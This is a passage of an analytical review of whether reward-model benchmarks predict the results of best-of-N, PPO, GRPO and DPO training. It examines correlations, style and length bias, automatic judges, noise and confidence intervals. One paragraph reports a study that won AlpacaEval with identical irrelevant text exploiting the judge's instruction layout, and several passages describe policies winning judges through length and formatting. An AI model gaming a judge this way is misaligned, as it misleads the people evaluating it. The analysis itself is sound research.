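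For the PPO check, Liu and colleagues used four Tulu 2.5 reward models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different data set, and the policies trained with them. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. That p-value is too low for four data points but fits 12, the number obtained by counting each reward model separately for math, code and safety. But three results from the same reward model are not independent, and with one point per reward model, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy as the benchmark score for math and safety but same-style comparisons for code. They give a plausible reason, but such choices make it easier to find a correlation.

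Liu and colleagues warn that the correlation may not hold for other base models, algorithms or settings. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, the correlation for RM-Bench became negative when the three deliberately spoiled reward models were excluded.

The counselling result is also fragile. *PRMB* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.70 for its own benchmark and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The p-values imply that nine reward models were ranked, which matches the number of scalar reward models on the leaderboard. With only nine, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking can shift the correlation by up to 0.13, about twice the difference between the two benchmarks. The paper also averages results over its four policies before ranking the reward models, so the correlation doesn't show whether the best reward model depends on the policy.

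*RMB* had reward models choose among five answers, drawn from either one policy or five. The paper matched policies to the difficulty of each test because the answers might otherwise have been too similar for the reward models to tell apart, the same problem that led Malik and colleagues to use a weak generator. It left out mixtures of answers from larger models because the reward models tended to favour one model's answers. The positive correlations therefore come from conditions that suit reward models. They also depend on using the relevant half of the benchmark, helpfulness or harmlessness. Among the top ten reward models, the rankings on the two halves correlated at −0.57, so an overall average could be a poor guide to either.

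CARB has the largest experiment, with GRPO runs using 17 reward models that varied in base model and training data. The runs had the same starting policy and KL penalty as Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. CARB scores accounted for over 60% of the variance in the results, compared with under 10% for M-RewardBench, a translation of the first RewardBench. CARB's experiment is more direct evidence on GRPO than the translation and ranking experiments, because those compared only a few reward signals.

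An $r^2$ of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. As with RewardBench 2 under PPO, a few very weak reward models could account for much of this correlation, so CARB's result would be more convincing if the correlation stayed high without them. Zhang and colleagues compare the benchmark separately with best-of-16 and with GRPO, but do not compare the two methods with each other.

### Best-of-16 and PPO with the same six reward models

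*Personalized RewardBench* does allow that comparison. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a rubric listing what the user wants an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to follow the rubric and another to avoid it. Human annotators rated both highly for accuracy and relevance, but the first averaged about 4.9 out of 5 on the rubric and the second about 1.5.

The downstream experiment used six published reward models. For best-of-16, each one chose among 16 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For PPO, each one provided the reward for training that same model, with no KL penalty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then judged how well the answers met the rubrics. The table shows averages across the three subject areas (arts, lifestyle and society), with ranks in brackets.

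| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.189 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |
| None (starting policy) | | 0.136 | 0.136 |

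Best-of-16 and PPO rank the reward models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Only Skywork's 3B and 8B models swap places, and this swap accounts for the entire rise in the benchmark's correlation from 0.26 with best-of-16 to 0.37 with PPO. The paper describes the increase as a predictive advantage that strengthens under PPO. However, the 8B model ranks above the 3B model under PPO only because of the lifestyle questions, where its policy scored 0.36. On the arts and society questions, its policy scored 0.04 and 0.02, far below the starting level and behind the 3B model's policy.

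This agreement is consistent with the results of Malik and colleagues, whose best-of-16 and PPO rankings differed mainly because of model lineage. None of these six reward models descends from Qwen, so any penalty for a lineage mismatch between reward model and policy could affect them all.

The benchmark agrees with either method much less than the methods agree with each other. InternLM2-1.8B is barely above chance on the benchmark but ranked second with both methods. Leaving it out raises the Spearman correlations to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. With it included, the Pearson correlations calculated from the table are −0.27 and −0.34, respectively. Whether the benchmark appears to predict downstream performance therefore depends on the correlation statistic, because Pearson, unlike Spearman, reflects how far this model scores below the others on the benchmark.

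A later robustness test in the same paper lists accuracies for the six reward models on the original answers that differ from the earlier ones by up to 6.5 points. With the later accuracies, the Spearman correlation is 0.43 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, the reverse of their earlier order. The paper supports its rankings with narrow confidence intervals, but these are for each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of answer pairs, not for a correlation across six reward models.

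The paper also reports NDCG, a score that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. Both methods score above 0.91, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for two older sets of test items. Much of that success probably comes from ranking InternLM2-7B first, which was a useful prediction but only a single correct choice.

### What a policy with 0.5 billion parameters can show

*Personalized RewardBench* uses a small policy so that any improvement comes from the reward model's guidance and not from the policy's own ability. A weak policy leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it also gives the reward models a different task from the one in the benchmark.

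In the benchmark, reward models compare two fluent Gemini answers. The judge gave answers written to follow the rubric an average score of 0.86, and answers written to avoid it 0.39. If the downstream scores use the same scale, as they appear to, even the answers written to avoid the rubric score higher on average than every policy in the experiment. Best-of-16 selection here means picking the best of 16 weak answers. InternLM2-1.8B may be good at that but bad at telling two polished answers apart. With a stronger policy, it might lose its second place, and the benchmark might then predict the downstream results better.

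PPO was also unstable. In 7 of the 18 combinations of reward model and subject area, the trained policy scored below its starting level, which never happened with best-of-16. The missing KL penalty makes such failures more likely, so the PPO ranking may partly reflect which reward models caused a small policy to collapse. Developers who use a penalty could see a different ranking.

The experiment doesn't test how well a policy adapts to individual users either. By default, the reward models score answers without access to the user's history, and the paper attributes their above-chance accuracy to an overlap between personal rubrics and generally good advice. A policy trained on such rewards can learn what users tend to want, but not how they differ.

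The results show only that two methods agreed on six reward models for one very small policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the best reward model can depend on the policy, so this agreement may not hold for larger policies. A natural next step would be to repeat the experiment with a 7B model from the same family and a KL penalty.

### Circularity between the benchmark and the outcome

A benchmark can also correlate with downstream results because the same rubric, prompts or judge shaped both. Suppose reward model $j$ has benchmark score $a_j$ and downstream result $b_j$, with

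$$a_j = k_j + s_j, \qquad b_j = u_j + s_j.$$

Here $k_j$ is a skill that only the benchmark measures, $u_j$ is an ability that matters only in use, and $s_j$ is how well the reward model fits a taste that both tests share, such as a liking for GPT-4o's style. If the three are independent and vary equally across reward models, the correlation is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(k+s)\,\mathrm{Var}(u+s)}} = \frac12.$$

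The benchmark would then seem to predict use moderately well, although the skill it was built to measure contributes nothing.

The overlap is greatest in *Personalized RewardBench*, which uses the same questions and rubrics for the benchmark and for judging the policies. The paper argues that a generic judge would miss what individual users want, which is a fair reason to use the rubrics. But the older test items it outperforms were not built from these rubrics, so the comparison favours the new benchmark. It also reports that its judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark pairs. The two answers in each pair differ sharply by design, so the figure doesn't show that the judge can tell apart two similar answers from a small policy.

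In *PRMB*, the correct answer to each item is the counsellor's reply from the original case. The downstream measure, BERTScore, compares the meanings of words in the selected answer with those in a counsellor's reply. A reward model that rewards the usual length and phrasing of these replies could do well on both tests without identifying good therapy. A helpful reply that takes the conversation in another direction could score badly. Some cases are synthetic, so the reference reply doesn't always come from a real counsellor. The paper acknowledges that BERTScore is a surface-level measure but considers it good enough for ranking reward models.

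RM-Bench shares prompts with the downstream tests used to validate it. Its math items come from MATH and its code items from an extended version of HumanEval, and the best-of-N check uses both MATH and HumanEval. XSTest supplies safety prompts for the benchmark and is also one of the tests for the PPO policies. A reward model exposed to these problems in training would have an advantage on both the benchmark and the downstream tests.

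It is harder to avoid using the same judge for both the benchmark and the outcome test. *RMB* built its preference pairs from answers scored by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard, one of its outcome tests, normally uses a GPT-4 model as the judge. GPT-4o helped write and check CARB, and it also rated the policies' answers on two of the three culture tests. The third test, INCLUDE, has fixed correct answers, which makes it the best safeguard against circularity in any of the five papers. Zhang and colleagues report a strong relationship there too, so bias in GPT-4o's ratings can't explain the whole result.

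Some overlap is appropriate when the developer's goal is exactly what the rubric describes. The overlap mainly weakens the claims that the benchmark would predict other outcomes and that it is better than a general benchmark. A fairer comparison would use an outcome that none of the benchmarks helped define.

### "Best-of-N accuracy" is a benchmark score

Several of these benchmarks report a "best-of-N accuracy", which is measured on answers fixed in advance. No policy generates new answers, so the score is not a result of best-of-N sampling. *RMB* uses the term for the same kind of score as RewardBench 2's best-of-4 accuracy.

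*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses this measure to test whether reward models adapt to different preferences. Each item has four answers in different styles and a prompt that makes one of them the right choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short formal answer, while a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a chatty explanation. The best of the 24 reward models tested reached 49.27%, compared with 25% for random choice. This score does not show how often best-of-4 sampling with that reward model would produce the best answer, because a policy's four answers to one prompt usually differ much less in style.

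Best-of-4 accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and two reward models each pick the best answer half the time. The rest of the time, one picks the second-best answer and the other picks the worst. Both have a best-of-4 accuracy of 50%, but the average quality of their choices is 0.95 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

Two reward models with nearly the same score can also differ in how consistently they rank answers when a prompt is reworded. The top scorer in *RMGAP* was a large Qwen3 model that ranked all four answers at once, just ahead of Skywork's 8B reward model at 49.16%. The Qwen3 model kept the same ranking across all three versions of the prompt in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for Skywork's.

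*RMB* gives some evidence that the stricter measure is useful, since that measure generally predicted best-of-5 results better than pairwise accuracy did. Zhou and Li did not test any downstream policies and left PPO and DPO experiments to future work.

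## Human votes, automatic judges and answer checking as measures of the result

Even when the reward models and optimisation method stay the same, the measure of success can change which reward model looks best. In experiments, people vote between two answers, another language model judges them, or a program checks each answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Votes come closest to measuring what users want, but users often prefer long, neatly formatted answers whether or not they are correct. Answer checks avoid this problem but work only for tasks whose answers can be checked. Automatic judges are cheap and repeatable, but they have their own biases.

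### Arena scores with and without style

The votes on the nine DPO policies came from about 6,120 people. At least half of them voted only once, so no single voter's taste had much influence. To see how much style had affected the votes, Frick and colleagues calculated a second set of Arena scores from the same votes. The calculation adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\left(s_i - s_j + \gamma \cdot z_{ij}\right).$$

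Here $s_i$ is the score of policy $i$, $z_{ij}$ lists the differences in length and markdown formatting between the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters respond to those differences. The style-controlled scores estimate how the policies would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. The table shows each policy's lead over the starting policy in Arena points.

| Reward model used for training | Ordinary lead | Style-controlled lead |
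|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 38 | 32 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 31 | 26 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 26 | 24 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 22 | 20 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 11 | 8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 | −7 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 | −7 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 | −7 |
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 50 | 52 |

The two Athene policies lose the most in absolute terms, about a sixth of their lead. They still rank first and second, so most of their advantage does not come from length or formatting. The top six keep their order, and the last three are too close together to rank meaningfully.

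Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on human votes predicts style-controlled Arena scores slightly less well than ordinary ones, while the correctness measures predict both equally well. A likely reason is that the benchmark's votes also reward style. A reward model that favors long answers, as the voters do, is more accurate on those votes, and the policy trained with it gains votes on Arena. Style control removes the policy's gain on Arena but not the reward model's gain in accuracy. Correctness measures don't reward style, so style control should affect their predictions less.

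But the effect is very small. Pearson correlations calculated from the published scores fall from 0.71 to 0.66 for accuracy on human votes, from 0.60 to 0.58 for mean accuracy on checked answers, and from 0.75 to 0.72 for accuracy on MATH answers. If the published tables list tied policies in their true order, the Spearman correlation for accuracy on human votes even rises from 0.63 to 0.70, entirely because the last three policies change places.

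Style control could not have changed much here, because the ordinary and style-controlled scores of the nine policies correlate at 0.997. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.997 corresponds to about 4.4 degrees. If a benchmark has correlation $\rho$ with one set of scores, its correlation with the other must lie between

$$\cos(\arccos\rho + 4.4^\circ) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\arccos\rho - 4.4^\circ).$$

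For $\rho = 0.71$, the range is 0.65 to 0.76. A negative correlation stronger than about −0.08 must stay negative, so a style bias of this kind can't explain a clearly negative result for the first RewardBench.

The style-controlled score isn't necessarily the better measure, because the regression doesn't separate useful length from padding. Some questions need a long answer, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. A developer who wants users to choose their product may care about the ordinary score, while a developer who wants to know whether the content improved has more reason to use the controlled score.

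### Answer checks disagree with one another

Changing the task can matter more than controlling for style. In PPE's best-of-32 tests, the questions change while the selection method and reward models stay the same. The table shows Spearman correlations between results on four of the five tests, calculated from the published scores of 13 reward models. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, MBPP-Plus tests coding, and IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions.

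| | MATH | MBPP-Plus | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| MATH | | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| MBPP-Plus | | | 0.16 |

Coding ranked the reward models differently from the other objective tests. InternLM2-7B-Reward came second of the 13 on MATH and first on IFEval, but twelfth on coding. OffsetBias came first on coding and ninth on MATH. A developer choosing between these two would pick InternLM2-7B-Reward based on MATH and OffsetBias based on coding, though both tests are objective.

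Length may explain part of this. A scorer that always picks the longer answer is correct on 50% of MATH pairs but only 31% of coding pairs, so a bias toward long answers hurts reward models more on code. OffsetBias's training data was designed to remove such biases. Frick and colleagues also prompted the policies to explain each part of their code in comments, because many of the programs were otherwise almost identical. This made the answers longer and may have made the coding test partly a test of resistance to length bias.

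Malik and colleagues found a different pattern in their best-of-16 experiment. Six of their seven tasks have checkable answers: GSM8K (school math), MATH, HumanEval+ (coding), BBH (a set of hard reasoning problems), IFEval and PopQA (short factual questions). The seventh, AlpacaEval 2, uses an automatic judge. The Factuality domain of RewardBench 2 had the highest correlation with downstream performance. The Math domain was an especially strong predictor of performance on both the math tasks, GSM8K and MATH, and the coding task, HumanEval+.

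IFEval and PopQA had lower correlations with both the benchmark and the other downstream tasks, which suggests that the benchmark is not the main reason. PopQA tests particular facts, and a reward model that hasn't learned a fact can't identify the right answer, however well it scores reasoning. IFEval gives credit only for following the rule, whatever the quality of the answer. A reward model trained on general preferences may well score an excellent answer that breaks the rule above a dull one that follows it.

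Malik and colleagues faced this conflict between answer quality and following instructions when they built their domain for precise instructions. They took all four answers to each prompt from the same language model to keep quality roughly equal, and removed the strictest rules, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The resulting domain has only 160 prompts, so a score near 37% has a standard error of almost 4 points. Fifteen reward models from their experiments on training length scored between 31% and 42%, about the spread that chance alone would produce, so the domain can't help much in choosing among reward models this similar.

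Focus and Ties also had lower correlations with the downstream results. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tasks directly tests the skills in these domains, so a low correlation doesn't mean the skills are worthless.

### What an average over seven tasks hides

The headline correlation of 0.87 is between two averages, and averaging can produce a high correlation from moderate ones. Suppose a benchmark has correlation $\rho$ with each of $k$ tasks, any two tasks have correlation $c$ with each other, and results vary equally on every task. The benchmark's correlation with the average result is then

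$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}.$$

With seven tasks, $\rho=0.6$ and $c=0.4$, this gives 0.86. The benchmark would predict the average very well but any one task only moderately, because task-specific errors partly cancel in the average. If the tasks were more alike, with $c=0.7$, the same $\rho$ would give only 0.70.

Averaging across tasks is reasonable for a general-purpose assistant, but a developer who needs a reward model for factual questions or strict formatting should look at the correlation for that task. Tasks on which results vary more also have more influence on a plain average. If the choice of reward model changes coding results by 20 points and factual results by 2, a ranking based on the average will mostly reflect coding results.

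### How answer checking goes wrong

Answer checks always give the same answer the same mark, but the mark can be wrong. Malik and colleagues left the DROP test out of their PPO average because of problems extracting answers. In the math domain of their benchmark, rounding, different units and longer answers caused errors in exact matching. A language model used as a grader also made mistakes, so they checked every item by hand. Frick and colleagues used a symbolic solver on MATH answers so that 7/4 and 1¾ would count as the same number.

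A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. A policy that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 99% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. A reward model that takes the reasoning into account may rightly give that answer a low score, which answer checking then counts as an error. To reduce this problem, Frick and colleagues removed most questions on which fewer than 10% of the sampled answers were correct.

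An answer check also measures only the feature it was built to check. Correct code may be hard to read, and a correct solution may be useless to a student who wanted an explanation. The two Athene policies won the Arena vote and kept most of their lead after style control. Answer checks alone could not have shown what voters liked about them.

### AlpacaEval and its length correction

AlpacaEval 2 is a common substitute for human votes. A policy answers 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, compares each answer with its own answer to the same prompt. The policy's win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the policy's answer. This costs far less than collecting thousands of human votes, and every policy is tested on the same prompts against the same reference answers.

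The judge likes long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could exploit this. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on whether they asked it to be brief or detailed. Their correction fits a regression of roughly this form to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{policy preferred}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh(\Delta L/s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

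Here $\theta$ is the policy's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ describe how length and difficulty affect this policy's results. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. The correction narrowed the range of win rates for brief and detailed answers to 41.9–51.6% and raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

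AlpacaEval may rank policies trained with different reward models poorly even if its correlation over a whole leaderboard is 0.98, because the leaderboard compares models of very different ability. If their Arena scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and the judge's errors are independent of those scores, a correlation of 0.98 implies errors of about 20 points. The nine DPO policies have a standard deviation of only 17 points, so 20-point errors would reduce the correlation among them to about 0.65.

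The length correction doesn't adjust for formatting or protect against answers written to manipulate the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the same irrelevant text as the answer to every prompt and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The text exploited the layout of the judge's instructions. A policy trained with a reward model is unlikely to discover this trick, but the result shows that a high win rate doesn't prove the answers are good.

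Papers published in 2026 still report AlpacaEval 2, and some of their policies beat the baseline more than 80% of the time. Differences between policies are harder to see at such high win rates, because a gain of 0.1 in log-odds adds 2.5 points to a win rate of 50%, but only 1.6 points at 80% and 0.5 points at 95%. Results from different papers also may not be comparable, since some papers, like *RankBuffer*, replace the standard judge with another model.

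### The same judge with different instructions

The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. In their summary for Arena readers, Frick and colleagues report testing several language models as judges with two sets of instructions, one from AlpacaEval and one from Arena-Hard, both automatic tests of chat models. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human votes, how well its ranking of 20 language models matched the human ranking, and how often it picked the correct answer.

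| Judge | Instructions | Human votes | Ranking of 20 models | MATH answers | Five checked tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 0.85 | 63% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena-Hard | 67.3% | 0.97 | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AlpacaEval | 62.8% | 0.88 | 64% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arena-Hard | 66.5% | 0.93 | 81% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 0.86 | 66% | 59% |
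| Llama-3.1-70B | Arena-Hard | 64.3% | 0.87 | 73% | 63% |

With Arena-Hard's instructions, Claude was 23 percentage points better at picking correct MATH answers than with the other instructions, but only 2 points better at predicting human votes. Under Arena-Hard's instructions, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the other two, which probably helps it notice mistakes. A policy that writes convincing but wrong solutions would therefore do better under the other instructions.

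Even a combination of several automatic judges agreed with only 68.6% of the human votes, although its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. Some disagreement with individual votes is unavoidable because voters disagree with one another about similar answers.

Judges also disagree about facts. To build the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the answers, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate answer in each set of four. The two models disagreed on around 30% of the items, which were discarded. Malik and colleagues also found that judges asked to rate each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10 often gave several answers the same rating. Experiments that use such ratings to measure results may therefore miss small differences between policies.

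### A long answer under different measures

Suppose we train two copies of the same policy, each with a different reward model. One reward model scores long, formatted answers higher, and its policy learns to write them without improving the content. Training with the other improves the content a little and leaves the style unchanged. An automatic judge then compares both policies with a baseline, and content, length and formatting add to the log-odds of winning as follows.

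| | Long, formatted policy | Better-content policy |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Length | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Formatting | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Win rate, uncorrected | 69% | 57% |
| Win rate, corrected for length | 60% | 57% |
| Win rate, corrected for length and formatting | 50% | 57% |

The long, formatted policy wins without a correction and still wins under a length correction like AlpacaEval's. It loses under a correction like Arena's, which covers both length and formatting. An answer check would also favour the other policy if that policy's better content included more correct answers.

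PPE's length-only scorer is a real, though extreme, example. It agreed with voters more often than some of the nine reward models did, but its average accuracy on checked answers is 46%, below every reward model in the same table. When it was used to pick the longest of 32 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen answer was correct 32% of the time, compared with 45% at the best number of candidates. Sampling more answers made the result worse by this measure, but a judge that favors longer answers might have recorded an improvement.

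### Studies that use more than one measure

Some of the experiments described earlier score the same policies in more than one way. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, the order of ArmoRM and Skywork's 27B model depended on the test. In *Chasing the Tail*, the extra training data helped under an automatic judge but not on HealthBench. These comparisons change the prompts along with the measure, so they don't isolate the measure's effect. The style-controlled Arena scores change only the measure, because they reuse the same votes on the same answers.

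Fudan NLP Lab reports that its *RMB* benchmark correlates positively with both kinds of automatic measure: Arena-Hard, which uses a judge, and MixEval, which is based on questions with reference answers. This agreement makes it less likely that one judge's preferences produced the whole result. However, two tests can both correlate positively with a benchmark and still rank different reward models first.

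Style may matter more for some outcomes than for others. Liu and colleagues used same-style pairs to predict code results because language models format most code answers alike. Choosing a benchmark score to suit the outcome is reasonable if the developer does so before seeing the downstream results.

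## How sampling and noise produce conflicting correlations

The correlation between benchmark scores and downstream results depends on which reward models are in the sample and how noisy each result is. Two experiments can therefore produce correlations with opposite signs even if neither contains a mistake. The main experiments differ widely in both the models they sample and the noise in their results.

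| Study | Reward models | How they were picked | Method | Policy | Outcome | Correlation with benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Trained with different shares of flipped labels | Best-of-1,280; PPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gold reward | Spearman 0.75; 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Popular, recent, high on the first RewardBench | Reward-labelled DPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena votes | Pearson 0.77 for PPE, negative for RewardBench |
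| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Published models and their own, wide range of scores | Best-of-16 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Seven tests | Pearson 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Their own, three of them deliberately bad | PPO | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Nine tests | Pearson 0.72, or −0.72 without the bad ones |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17 | Varied base models, data and scores | GRPO | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Three culture tests | $r^2$ above 0.6 for CARB, below 0.1 for M-RewardBench |
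| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Published models from two developers | Best-of-16; PPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Users' rubrics | Spearman 0.26; 0.37 |

### Similar reward models give lower correlations

Benchmark scores explain part of the variation in downstream results, and everything else adds scatter. If a sample contains only reward models with similar benchmark scores, the explained part shrinks while the scatter stays the same, so the correlation falls, an effect called range restriction.

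Let $r$ be the correlation over the full range of reward models, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of benchmark scores in the narrower sample divided by that in the full range. If the total variance of the results is 1, the benchmark explains $r^2$ of it and the scatter is $1-r^2$. In the narrower sample the explained part is only $r^2u^2$, which gives

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

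With $r=0.87$, the correlation drops to about 0.47 when $u=0.3$ and to 0.17 when $u=0.1$. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter everywhere.

Leaving out the three of Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models that have flipped labels, which are also the three with the lowest benchmark scores, cuts the standard deviation of the scores from 18.1 to 6.6. The range-restriction formula then predicts that the correlation with best-of-16 results will fall from 0.91 to 0.63, and the actual figure is 0.65. For PPO, it predicts a fall from 0.72 to 0.35, but the actual figure is −0.72. Range restriction is therefore enough to explain the change for best-of-16 but not for PPO.

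Range restriction alone can't reverse a correlation, because $r'$ always has the same sign as $r$. A negative value must have another cause, and with nine reward models, chance is a realistic possibility. If the true correlation in such a narrow group were 0.47, about one sample in ten would still give a negative value, and if it were 0.17, about one in three would.

Selecting on two criteria can also produce a negative correlation, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Frick and colleagues chose reward models that were both popular and high-scoring. If popularity partly reflects how well a reward model works in practice, one with a modest RewardBench score would get into the sample only if it worked well, while one with a top score might get in anyway. Within the sample, high scores would then go with worse results, even if the two were unrelated among reward models in general. This might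 have contributed to the negative correlation with RewardBench, but there is no way to tell from the published data.

The selection also makes the comparison between PPE and the first RewardBench somewhat unfair. Choosing reward models by RewardBench score narrows the range of RewardBench scores directly but the range of PPE scores only indirectly, which may explain some of PPE's advantage.

### Noise in the downstream results

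Even a perfect benchmark can't predict the random part of a result. If both the benchmark and the downstream results contain independent noise, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y},\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance}+\text{noise variance}}.$$

Here $\rho_x$ is the reliability of the benchmark scores and $\rho_y$ is the reliability of the downstream results. This effect, called attenuation, pulls a correlation towards zero without changing its sign, as range restriction does.

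The Arena votes were quite reliable. The nine DPO policies' scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, and their confidence intervals imply a voting error of about 5 points. That gives a reliability of 0.92, which would lower a correlation by only 4%. However, the confidence intervals don't include random variation from training, because Frick and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward model. If retraining typically moved a policy's score by 10 Arena points, or about 1.4 percentage points in win rate, reliability would be about 0.6, and even a perfect benchmark would be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.77.

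Noise is a bigger problem for the nine matched reward models in the PPO experiment, whose policies all scored within 1.2 points of one another, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. Malik and colleagues don't report repeated PPO runs with the same reward model, so any estimate of run-to-run variation has to come from other evidence.

Three 2026 papers report the standard deviation across random seeds for related kinds of training. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, GRPO runs with 1.5B and 7B models had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.44 points on an average of six math tests. *QLPO*, which compares GRPO with a method for shortening answers, reports 0.7 points for a 3B model and 0.5 for a 7B model on an average of five tests. *Correctness vs Efficiency* reports about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and less than 0.5 at 32B for reinforcement learning on code. These figures are a rough guide because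 each comes from only three seeds and none is for PPO with a learned reward model.

All of them are larger than 0.39 except possibly the one for the 32B model. The PPO experiment gives similar evidence. It included two pairs of near-identical reward models, whose policies differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points. These differences correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.76, although this also includes chance in training the reward models. Noise alone could therefore explain the whole spread among the nine policies, in which case there is no real order for a benchmark to predict.

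The noise may have been smaller than this, since averaging over nine tests and reporting the best checkpoint could both reduce it. If its standard deviation were 0.3, reliability would be 0.41, and a perfect benchmark would have an expected correlation of 0.64. The weak correlations among the matched reward models would still provide little evidence about the benchmark's quality.

Run-to-run variation can also be much larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, fine-tuned a 35B model with three seeds and got accuracies 7.7 points apart. That was more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that it tested. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. It uses the standard formula for the number of runs needed for each of two configurations,

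$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 runs of each configuration. With a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, detecting a half-point difference between two reward models would still take 16 runs with each.

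Larger differences are easier to establish. *The Illusion of Diversity* compared its method with GRPO on the same three seeds and found gains of 1.9 to 2.4 points every time. *QLPO* reported accuracy gains of only 0.3 and 0.4 points, which it describes as small relative to seed variation.

When two benchmarks are assessed on the same policies, a high correlation for one can rule out noise as the main reason for the other's failure. Zhang and colleagues used the same 17 GRPO policies to assess CARB and M-RewardBench. CARB explained over 60% of the variance in the results, so at least about 60% of that variance must be real rather than sampling error. Noisy training therefore can't be the main reason for M-RewardBench's failure.

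*R-Align* similarly compares two scores for the same generative reward models. Ordinary accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of RLHF, while a score that also considers the reward model's written reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. The policies' results were therefore evidently reliable enough to predict. However, the accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, so range restriction may explain much of the lower correlation.

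### Confidence intervals

Fisher's approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for a correlation across $n$ independent reward models:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

For the headline PPE correlation of 0.77 with nine reward models, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95, so the benchmark could be nearly useless or almost perfect for this protocol. For the best-of-16 correlation of 0.87 with 113 reward models, the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.91. With 17 reward models, a correlation of 0.77, about the minimum implied by CARB's $r^2$, has an interval from 0.46 to 0.91. With the four reward models in RM-Bench's PPO check, the interval runs from −0.87 to 0.99, which includes almost every possible value.

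The interval for the 113 reward models is probably too narrow. Many of them share a base model, training data or developer, so they tend to succeed and fail together. If they carried only as much information as 30 independent models, the interval would be 0.74 to 0.94. That would still be strong evidence of a positive correlation for this policy and these tests.

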